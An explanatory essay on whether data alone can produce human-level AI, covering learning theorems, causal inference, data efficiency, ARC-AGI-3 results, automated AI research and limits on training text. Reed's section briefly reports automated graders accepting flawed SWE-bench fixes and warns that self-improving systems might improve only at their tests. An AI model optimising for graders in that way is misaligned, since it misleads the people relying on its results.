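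A critic could answer that people supply the important assumptions when they choose a network for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could make this choice with surprisingly little data. If it tried 100 million models and kept the one that did best on 20,000 examples, its estimate of that model's accuracy would be less than 3.4 percentage points too high, with more than 99 percent probability. They add that a nearly state-of-the-art image network fits into 280 characters of code, though that code relies on a large library that people wrote.

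This is a good reply to the idea that every field needs its own learner, but it is less convincing as evidence that a preference for simplicity is enough for everything people can do. Goldblum and colleagues note that Transformers do a limited amount of calculation for each input and fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure. In the planet experiments, small changes in method determined whether a model learned ellipses or gravity. A learner may also be unable to find a short description even when one exists. For example, a good cipher is a short program, so its output is simple by Kolmogorov's measure, but the output looks like noise without the key.

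The theorem applies to people too. Averaged over all 16 mushroom worlds, human foragers do no better than a coin flip, so the theorem alone can't show that machines will fall short of people.

### Observing and acting

A learner can know every pattern in its data and still not know what would happen if somebody intervened. Suppose that two colleagues, Ana and Ben, each come to the office on half of all days, and the attendance record shows that they make the same choice 80 percent of the time:

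| | Ben in | Ben at home |
|---|---|---|
| Ana in | 40% of days | 10% |
| Ana at home | 10% | 40% |

Ana might toss a coin each morning to decide what to do, and Ben might then copy her on 80 percent of days and do the opposite on the rest. Or Ben might toss the coin and Ana might respond to him in the same way. Both explanations produce exactly the figures in the table.

Now their manager orders Ana to come in tomorrow. If Ben copies Ana, he will come in with probability 0.8. If Ana copies Ben, the order doesn't affect him, and the probability that he comes in stays at 0.5. Another ten years of attendance records would make these percentages more exact but wouldn't help the manager decide which answer is right.

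Statisticians write the observed figure as P(Ben in | Ana in), which is 0.8 under both explanations. They write the effect of the order as P(Ben in | do(Ana in)), which is 0.8 under one and 0.5 under the other. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who sorts questions into three levels. The first, seeing, covers what one observation indicates about another. The second, doing, covers what an action would bring about. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened if someone had acted differently, given what did happen.

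Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that observations usually leave such questions open. They describe a world by a structural causal model, which contains hidden background factors, a probability for each combination of their values, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from the background factors and other observed variables. They represent an action by replacing the function for the variable acted on with a fixed value. The manager's order replaces whatever rule Ana was following with "in".

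In a given model, doing "collapses" into seeing if every other model with the same observed probabilities predicts the same effects for every action. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the models in which any level collapses into a lower one have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. Doing never collapses into seeing. Whenever the observed variables are correlated, one can construct a rival model in which a hidden factor sets all of them and none affects another. For Ana and Ben, that factor could be a scheduler who sends them both instructions every morning.

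Even a lack of correlation doesn't show that one thing has no effect on another. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models in which the recorded data contain no correlation between taking a treatment and recovering. In one, the treatment does nothing, but in the other, giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from a half to three quarters, because the patients it would cure never choose to take it.

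Confusing the levels can lead to deaths. In another of their examples, 74 percent of the patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32 percent of those who didn't. A system trained on these records would learn, correctly, that taking the drug predicts survival. But only 25 percent would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40 percent if no one did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribed it for a symptom that only resistant people have, so the patients who took it were already likely to live. About 90 percent of the untreated survivors would have died if they had taken it.

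The theorem rules out getting answers about actions from observations alone, but it allows getting them from observations combined with assumptions, as the field of causal inference does. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that this requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Some of these assumptions are fairly weak. For example, the attendance record might also cover a third colleague, Carla, whose days in the office are related to Ben's but unrelated to Ana's. If Ana copied Ben, her days would also be related to Carla's, unless two influences happened to cancel out exactly. If we assume that such coincidences don't happen, we can conclude that Ana isn't copying Ben, and that ordering Ben to come in won't bring her in.

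A language model's training text contains information about doing as well as observing. The model only reads, but the people who wrote the text described clinical trials, repairs that worked, and what happened when they unplugged the router. Similarly, the attendance file would contain information about doing if it included a note that the manager had ordered Ana in on ten randomly chosen days and that Ben came in on eight of them. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that answering a question at one level takes knowledge from that level or a higher one, and the manager's note would provide such knowledge for a question about doing.

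Critics of language models call them "causal parrots" that repeat causal statements they have read but can't work out new ones. The theorem doesn't settle whether the critics are right, because that depends on what models learn from such text. The evidence from the last few years is mixed. The Othello models learned far more than they could have repeated from memory, but the taxi models did badly when researchers closed a few streets, an intervention that their records of ordinary trips didn't cover.

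A system can also act for itself, as in reinforcement learning, which Bareinboim and colleagues place at the level of doing. The manager could usually find out who copies whom by ordering Ana in on 20 days. Ben would come in on about 16 of them if he copies her and about 10 if he doesn't.

But the orders must not depend on anything else that affects Ben. If the manager orders Ana in only on busy days, when Ben would have come anyway, the results will be misleading. Recordings of experts at work have the same weakness. The doctors in the drug example were acting on the world, but a system that learns from their prescriptions without seeing the symptom they responded to could draw exactly the wrong conclusion. Adding actions to a dataset helps much more if the learner chose them itself or can see why someone else chose them.

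### A claimed proof of intractability

A learner with suitable assumptions and the right kind of data might still take far too long to find the pattern. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that this is true of learning human-like behaviour.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. A machine that does a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to finish the second method.

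The paper gives an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, many advantages. The data contains no errors, sampling uses no resources, and Ingenia can use any existing or future learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist.

Ingenia receives pairs (s, b) from a distribution D, where s is a situation written as a string of n bits and b is something a person did in it. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

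Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is therefore the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. Ingenia may fail often, as long as its probability δ(n) of finding such a program isn't negligible. Both ε(n) and δ(n) count as non-negligible if they are at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large.

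The program only has to do slightly better than guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours suit each situation, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time. If each situation is described in n = 100 bits and the required margin is 1/n², a program that succeeded 1.01 percent of the time would pass. The paper's main result, the Ingenia theorem, is that no tractable method can produce even a program like this.

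The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The solver receives samples, each pairing a string x with a single bit y, and must decide which of two cases holds. Either some fast program of at most k bits predicts y perfectly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The solver is guaranteed that one of these is true.

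A cipher shows why these cases may not be easy to tell apart. If y is one bit of an encrypted version of x, anyone with the key can write a short program that predicts y every time, but without the key the samples look like coin tosses. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method that solves the engineering problem.
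2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and feed its samples to the method, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This procedure is fast and nearly always right, so it solves a puzzle that no fast procedure can solve. Ingenia's method therefore can't exist.

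They conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades, however impressive they look, will be "decoys" that behave differently from people in an enormous number of situations.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto objects to the second step because the meaning of D changes partway through. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, including the output of a cipher. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method works on every such distribution. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, and it may well fail on ciphers.

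Guerzhoy's best evidence is that the proof doesn't depend on what people are like, so it would still work if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the correct labels of ImageNet photographs". Yet networks already label those photographs well. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because such puzzles are hard in general, when some have a special structure that makes them easy.

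Someone might try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour includes the hard cases, since people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encrypting a message. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data includes the intermediate steps on the paper. If the data leaves out both the steps and a secret key, nobody could learn the task, but that failure isn't interesting because a person who saw only the original messages and their encrypted versions would fail too. A machine can therefore be human-level without succeeding at this task.

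Proofs of this kind face a deeper difficulty when they concern one particular distribution. Guerzhoy notes that every computable function has some model that suits it. In the extreme, a "learning method" could ignore the samples and print a finished program for human behaviour. Such a program must exist if thought is computation, and the method would be fast, but nobody knows how to write it. Complexity theory can show that no method works on every source of data, but it can show much less about how hard it is for engineers to find one that works on a particular source.

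Existing language models also seem to meet the paper's own standard for at least one kind of human behaviour, writing the next word, where the situation is the text so far. Chinchilla typically gave a probability of about 14 percent to the token the writer used, out of tens of thousands of possible tokens. Even if a few hundred tokens were acceptable each time, random guessing would succeed only about 1 percent of the time.

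No single system can strictly refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with n, but van Rooij and colleagues apply the theorem to real systems, which they think must fail even this low standard. They allow exceptions only for trivially simple situations, and a page of text is not trivially simple. They also argue that AI systems look less human under more demanding tests, which may be true but has to be shown for each test.

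Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. In a workshop paper from the same year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) also questions the usual assumption in such arguments that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but no one has proved it. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something almost impossibly unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks that anyone who has to choose should sooner doubt P ≠ NP.

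This argument is suggestive, but it gives little support to the claim that data alone is enough. Evolution worked through living things surviving or dying over billions of years, not by imitating samples of human behaviour, so its success shows little about how hard it is to learn that behaviour from a dataset. Guerzhoy also says that he hasn't proved that human behaviour is learnable, only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that it isn't.

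### Which version of the claim each theorem affects

The claim that data is enough concerns known methods, which have assumptions built into them. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore counts only against a version that hardly anyone defends, in which data is enough even for a learner with no built-in assumptions.

The causal hierarchy theorem applies to a version of the claim that people might really hold. Someone who expects a system to learn to run a business from sales records, or to treat patients from hospital files, has to explain where its knowledge of cause and effect will come from. They can reasonably answer that data includes experiments, written reports of experiments and the system's own actions, but then the claim is no longer about the big collections of passively recorded data that Marcus had in mind in 2016.

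If the argument from van Rooij and colleagues did apply to human behaviour, it would defeat every version of the claim. It would also end Marcus's hope for better learning methods, since Ingenia already has every possible method. As it stands, the argument affects only the claim that some method could learn from any source of data at all.

Guerzhoy (2026) classifies many sceptical arguments that sound like claims of impossibility as claims about how much a model can learn from a feasible amount of data. One is Pearl's objection that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions and that machine learning systems can't do it. Guerzhoy finds no argument that a large network couldn't represent such reasoning if it learned it. That leaves the question of how many examples the network would need, and none of the three theorems includes a number for human behaviour.

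## Why do machines need so much more data than people, and can that change?

People learn to talk, drive and do most jobs from far less data than current models use. Machines may always need more, in which case somebody will have to collect an enormous dataset for nearly every skill. But if better learning algorithms can close the gap, today's data shortage is largely due to the limits of current ones.

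### How large the gap is

Patel estimated the gap in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which he says comes to about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a millionfold.

Patel's total of 200 million words for people is probably too high. At 2,000 words an hour, reaching it in 18 years would take 15.2 hours a day, which is longer than small children are awake. Twelve hours a day would give about 158 million words. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest for models trained on small amounts of text, use estimates that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 36 million to 126 million in 18 years. But Patel's ratio is at the top of his own range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million,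 and a model would have to train on 200 trillion to reach a million times. The gap remains large even with these corrections.

Patel's comparison with driving is harder to check because he gives no figure for how much data Waymo or Tesla trained on. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if all 16 years of earlier physical experience count as training data, Patel thinks the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, though this ratio is only a rough guess. At 12 waking hours a day, 16 years is about 70,000 hours, so the companies would have needed 70 million to 700 million hours of driving, or 2 billion to 21 billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

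The gap also shows up on single problems. A student might work through a textbook exercise once or twice, while a model training with reinforcement learning may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

A model can be worth training even if it needs far more data than a person. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never be ready to work, but a model can read it once and use what it learned in billions of conversations. Patel therefore expects AI companies to do well on common office tasks even if the gap in data efficiency doesn't shrink. The gap matters most for rare or new tasks, where nobody can prepare the examples in advance.

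### What children can learn from what they hear

Linguists were arguing about how little language children hear long before language models existed. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to explain the grammar they end up with, and in 1980 he named this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

The usual example is how children learn to form English questions. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. "The dog that is barking is hungry" contains "is" twice, and the correct rule moves the one in the main clause. A child who had learned to move the first one would ask, "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Both rules give the right answer for short sentences, which are most of what a child hears. Yet when the psychologists Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got thirty children aged three to five to ask such questions in 1987, none of the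 children made that mistake, though they made others.

The argument has four steps:

1. Children reliably settle on the correct rule.
2. Nearly all the sentences they hear fit a wrong rule equally well.
3. A learner with no preference between the rules would often pick the wrong one.
4. So children bring a preference with them.

The third step is an everyday example of the no-free-lunch theorem, and few people deny that children have some built-in preferences. Chomsky's more controversial claim is that these preferences are specific to language. His critics think a general preference for simple or nested patterns could be enough. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed the second step in 2002, arguing that sentences that reveal the correct rule are more common than linguists had assumed.

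Chatbots get these questions right, but they are trained on far too much text to be a fair test. In 2023, Yedetore and colleagues ran a fairer one by training two kinds of network, an LSTM and a Transformer, on about nine million words of speech from recordings of children and their families. Both learned to predict the speech well, but when forming questions, they behaved more as if they had learned the wrong rule. This supports Chomsky's view that the speech alone doesn't teach the rule to just any learner. It doesn't show whether the missing preference is specific to language.

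The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, gives entrants 10 million or 100 million words to train on, much of it transcribed speech, subtitles and children's books. Its tests mostly cover grammar and short comprehension exercises. The organisers reported that the first round's winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. These entries learned by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. Many other teams tried giving their models easy text before hard text, as parents do, but mostly gained little.

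The winning models used about as many words as a child encounters, but they trained on that text many times. In the 2024 round, the organisers found that entries using more compute generally did better, and the following year they limited entrants to ten passes through the text. Some of these models' apparent sample efficiency therefore comes from extra computation on the same words.

Still, the results suggest that machines need much less data for grammar than Patel's ratio implies. Models seem to use most of their trillions of tokens to learn other things, such as facts, programming and the habits of different professions. A person can become a lawyer after hearing and reading a few hundred million words, but a BabyLM winner could not do the job, so the gap between machines and people is much wider for that kind of learning than for syntax.

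### Is the comparison fair?

One objection is that people don't start from nothing, because billions of years of evolution were a kind of pre-training that a model has to catch up on. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of that training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but its roughly 3 billion letters each take one of four values, so it fits in about 750 megabytes. He estimates that a leading model has about 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 10 terabytes, more than 13,000 times as much, so our genes can't contain a trained model of that size.

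Evolution could have encoded a very good learning procedure in the genome. Patel thinks it found something like the right settings and training goals, and that each person then learns the equivalent of the parameters. That is a big concession to the objection, because a short program can contain the assumptions that make learning fast. The genome's small size shows that the missing ingredient may be compact, but it could still be hard to find, as a short cipher key can be.

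Patel also replies that if pre-training only made up for evolution, a pre-trained model should learn new skills as quickly as an educated adult. An adult doesn't need a hundred professors to pick up another programming language, but developers still pay hundreds of experts to teach a pre-trained model one professional skill.

People also learn by seeing, hearing and touching. Patel estimates that with all the senses included, a person takes in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would shrink the gap from a factor of nearly a million to about a thousand. But he argues that the extra sensory data can't explain human intelligence, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

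This reply relies on cases where only one sense is missing. A blind child still hears and handles things, and a deaf child still sees, so the evidence shows that no particular sense is essential, but not that a mind could develop on words alone. Early experience does matter, since deaf children who don't get a sign language early in life often have lasting trouble with grammar. In BabyLM's 2024 round for models that learned from both pictures and text, no team beat the organisers' baselines. That is weak support for Patel, since it may only mean that nobody yet knows how to use the pictures.

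Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, about twenty times Patel's estimate for a leading model's parameters. But by the standard scaling law, even unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed by a factor of only about 8.5. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that this limit applies to loss, and that a small fall in loss might suddenly improve how fast a model learns a new task. That could happen, but the reader offered no evidence that it has.

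Another reader made the stronger objection that loss is a poor way to compare people with language models, because people would be much worse at predicting the next token. The reader suggested measuring how well a trained model learns from material in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed, which developers call in-context learning.

By this measure, the gap can disappear. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit in tests of this kind came from the translated examples and little from the grammar explanations, so the model may not have learned the way a student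 would.

The fairest comparison for a new skill is between a person and a model learning it from a prompt, because both start with everything they already know. But the model's new knowledge lasts only as long as the prompt, while someone who starts a new job keeps learning it for years. Davidson adds, in a footnote to his Forethought essay, that learning in a prompt is much less flexible than human learning and doesn't work over such long periods.

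### Buying skill with data

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system's performance is a poor measure of its intelligence, which he defined as efficiency in acquiring skills. A developer with unlimited data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can bring a system to any level of skill without making it better at learning.

Leaving out some weights, his measure averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

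difficulty of generalization / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet measures intelligence as a fraction. The numerator is larger when the task differs more from what the system has practised, and the denominator counts what its designers built in and what it has learned from. AlphaGo Zero had played 4.9 million games by the time it beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. By this measure, the professional may be the more intelligent player even though AlphaGo Zero would win every game.

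If Chollet is right, extra data can make a system more skilful but not more intelligent, unless it also helps the system learn later tasks from less data. Big data alone would then not be enough to produce general intelligence in his sense, however many exams the system passed.

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this directly. It consists of small puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games assume only basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent.

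The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the number of actions, because wasted moves show how much experience a player needed. Under the launch rules, the score for each level was a good human player's action count divided by the model's, then squared. If the person needed 10 actions and the model 100, the model got 1 percent. That player was the second best of ten newcomers, so ordinary people don't score 100 percent either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

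Scores then rose very quickly, but they depended heavily on how the test was run. In ARC Prize's Standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories instead of cutting them off.

| Model | 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | |
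| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Opus 5 figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the two Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the highest scores for the two newest models. The split between set-ups comes from a short news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which gives Claude Fable 5.2 the best Standard score, at 81.2 percent.

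The difference between the columns seems to come mostly from memory. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best Standard score. OpenAI had found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol. The set-up at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

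People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the Provider Adapter matches how they play more closely. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rightly rules out software built for the benchmark. At launch, an earlier Claude model with hand-made software scored 97.1 percent on one familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

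These results count against the view that machines can't learn efficiently. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in their use of actions. It now says that models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

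However, the count of actions leaves out everything the model learned before the game began, including from its trillions of training tokens. Chollet's measure would put those tokens in the denominator. Human players also bring decades of experience, so the test can't show how much of Astra's advantage came from prior training.

Developers may also have trained their models for this particular kind of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 beat its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't show what Anthropic trained the model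 on.

If he is right, the training taught the models to learn new puzzle games quickly, since the ARC-AGI-3 games used for scoring were still new to them. Within that range of tasks, data would have produced the efficiency that Chollet contrasts with skill gained from data. His definition would still hold, because it requires efficiency over a wide range of tasks, but the line between skill and intelligence would be much less sharp. It would then matter how wide a range of tasks a given amount of data can train models to learn quickly. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, and points out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

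There is also evidence that fast learning on a narrow range of tasks needs little data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports competitive results on ARC puzzles from networks with only 7 million parameters and no pre-training. These specialized networks could not hold a conversation, but they show that a method suited to its task can replace a great deal of text.

### Would automated research close the gap?

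AI companies hope to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. A reader of Patel's essay called this circular, since it relies on inefficient learners to discover efficient learning. The plan is expensive but not circular, because evolution produced people, who learn efficiently, without learning anything itself.

Davidson defends a version of the plan in his Forethought essay of September 2026. He considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while compute stays roughly constant. He answers the objection that the resulting systems would still need millions of examples of every job by arguing that they would use a new learning algorithm, which would need no more examples than a person does.

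Davidson separates a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind used the same algorithm, AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, to train networks for both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and then used it for images, sound and robot control. Humans evolved their ability to learn on the savanna and can now use it to study string theory. Davidson therefore argues that an efficient algorithm developed on digital tasks should also work on jobs outside the data centre, although the networks it trained on those digital tasks might not.

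Davidson expects data to cause trouble at three points. First, a scarcity of records of good research judgement could significantly delay the automation of AI research. The second problem begins once the systems surpass the human experts they learn from. Developers have improved their data mostly by removing bad material and paying for expert work. These methods raise quality towards what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, the best data that anyone can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. An expert's recorded demonstration of how to design an experiment is near this ceiling.

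Once a system has learned all it can from existing demonstrations, it has to construct better ones itself, for example by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the result. Davidson thinks this is possible because checking a hard answer is easier than finding it, but he expects it to be slower than learning from existing demonstrations.

The third problem is what he calls a paradigm tax. Current models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use it in different ways. A technique an AI invents next year will have none. Adding a paper about it to the training data won't help much while models still learn poorly from a few examples. The system would have to produce a large and varied literature about the technique, or its designers would have to make it learn better from less data. Until then, an AI could fall behind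 human researchers on methods it had just invented, even if it matched them on the methods it inherited.

Davidson argues that neither the ceiling nor the tax would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose the first big step would have taken four months and the second one month. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take six months and a month and a half, so the second is still faster than the first. He would be surprised if these effects made the explosion take more than twice as long.

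The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the handicap being about the same at every step. If making data became harder with each step above the ceiling, the growing handicap could cancel the acceleration. Davidson argues that no human data is available for either step, so its absence can't affect the second more than the first. That addresses the loss of human data, but it doesn't show that making good data stays equally hard as the systems move further beyond what people can check.

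Another weakness is Davidson's treatment of algorithms that pay off only in bigger training runs. He concedes that they could "very plausibly" block an intelligence explosion, because compute would hardly grow during one, but he classes this as a compute bottleneck and doesn't pursue it. The problem deserves more weight in any forecast than his essay gives it, because Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured algorithmic gain to improvements of this kind.

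A reader of the Forethought essay also suggested that progress might not accelerate at all until machines learn about as efficiently as people. As the field changes, researchers must use only a handful of results to keep reassessing which ideas are promising. If that judgement is essential, automated researchers that learn inefficiently would be weak at the skill they need to make machines learn more efficiently.

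### Where Davidson and Reed part

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) that better learning algorithms would leave most of the problem unsolved. He thinks the relevant data doesn't exist for most valuable tasks, so even an algorithm that learned a thousand times more from each example would have no examples to learn from.

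The web has plenty of writing about such tasks, but Reed distinguishes a description of a task from a record of somebody doing it. The two are nearly the same for programming, because code is both the text and the work, but very different for negotiating a deal. Reed compares training on advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. His example is the card game Dominion, where he says Claude gives persuasive strategic advice but isn't much good at playing.

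Reed doubts that simulation can make up for the missing data. The designers of a simulation need to know what counts as success, and automated graders often misjudge it. He cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, that the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes the graders accepted. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A system that improved itself against tests inside a data centre might get better only at the tests.

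Some information isn't available to any simulator. Reed borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that people's choices in a market reveal what they want. Before a product goes on sale, there is no record of how customers responded to it, so no system, however clever, can look that up. Reed concludes that AI would have to work in the real economy to become good at most of what happens there.

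Davidson agrees that even a very efficient learner needs real data to learn a real job. He calculates that 1,000 people in an occupation would provide about 300 years of experience if they recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months. Hayek's point also applies to people, since a new shopkeeper has no record of customers' choices either and learns about them by opening the shop. For Davidson's argument to hold, a machine must learn as fast as the shopkeeper once it starts, but it can know little beforehand.

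*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the news site Transformer, draws on interviews with Davidson and Reed. It describes their central disagreement as one about how much real-world data a machine needs. That disagreement rests on another about testing. Davidson assumes that researchers can develop a learning algorithm on digital tasks, test it on other digital tasks and a few real ones, and tell from the results that it will work nearly everywhere. Reed denies that anyone could tell a good general learning algorithm from a bad one without trying it on a varied set of real problems.

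Davidson and Reed both use evolution as evidence. Davidson argues that it shows how well a learning algorithm can handle new kinds of tasks, since people can learn algebra and accountancy although evolution never selected for either. Reed points out that evolution tested every version of the algorithm on real problems. Both observations are correct, but this single example can't show whether testing on a collection of games, programs and office software would have worked as well as testing on the savanna.

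Davidson's argument depends on data efficiency carrying over from one field to another, and people are his only example of that. His other examples show only that a data-hungry method can work in many fields. The Transformer carried over from text to pictures and robots, but it needed a huge new dataset each time. Patel notes that millions of hours of demonstrations still haven't produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work, although a person can learn to operate a robot remotely within hours. AlphaZero's algorithm carried over between games whose rules a computer can simulate perfectly.

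Self-driving cars are the closest test outside games. The Transformer article cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that developers had followed a path similar to AlphaZero's. The cars took decades, while AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, because each round of improvement had to wait for driving on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. But those cars used the inefficient learning methods that Davidson expects to replace, so they only show what happens without his algorithm. A direct test would take a system that had learned to learn quickly on software alone, give it the same few weeks of training as a new employee in an unfamiliar physical job, and compare the two.

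## Is the supply of data running out, and can more be made?

Until someone finds a way for models to learn as efficiently as people do, developers who want better models have to keep finding more data. For pre-training, that data has mostly been web text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that each year web text grows by about 3 percent, while the compute that developers use for pre-training quadruples. The best amount of training text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so four times the compute calls for about twice the text.

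### Counting the web

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of when training text will run out. The first version predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. The researchers revised the estimate in June 2024, this time starting from the number of web pages in Google's search index.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
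|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion |
| Plain text on a page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw stock | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough to train on | | 10 to 40 percent |
| Gain from repetition | | 3 to 5 times |
| Usable stock | about 300 trillion tokens | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

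The first three central figures give about 440 trillion tokens. The published 510 trillion comes from a simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each.

Developers get better models by discarding most of this text. Villalobos and colleagues cite one team that did best with about a tenth of its original web pages and gained nothing by adding the rest. They therefore count only 10 to 40 percent of the text, after removing duplicates, but then raise the total because a model can usefully read the same text several times. If a fifth of the raw stock is good enough and repetition multiplies it by four, 510 trillion tokens become about 400 trillion. Epoch AI, the institute behind the study, estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If repetition multiplies the stock by three to five, those 300 trillion tokens include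 only 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. The training sets of notable language models had grown 2.4 times a year, and the largest in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, 10 trillion becomes 300 trillion in just under four years. The second projection starts from compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and Hoffmann and colleagues' advice comes to about 20 tokens per parameter, so the best amount of text is

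D = √(20C/6)

where C is the training compute. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 410 trillion tokens. Giving the two projections equal weight, they expected a single training run to use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032.

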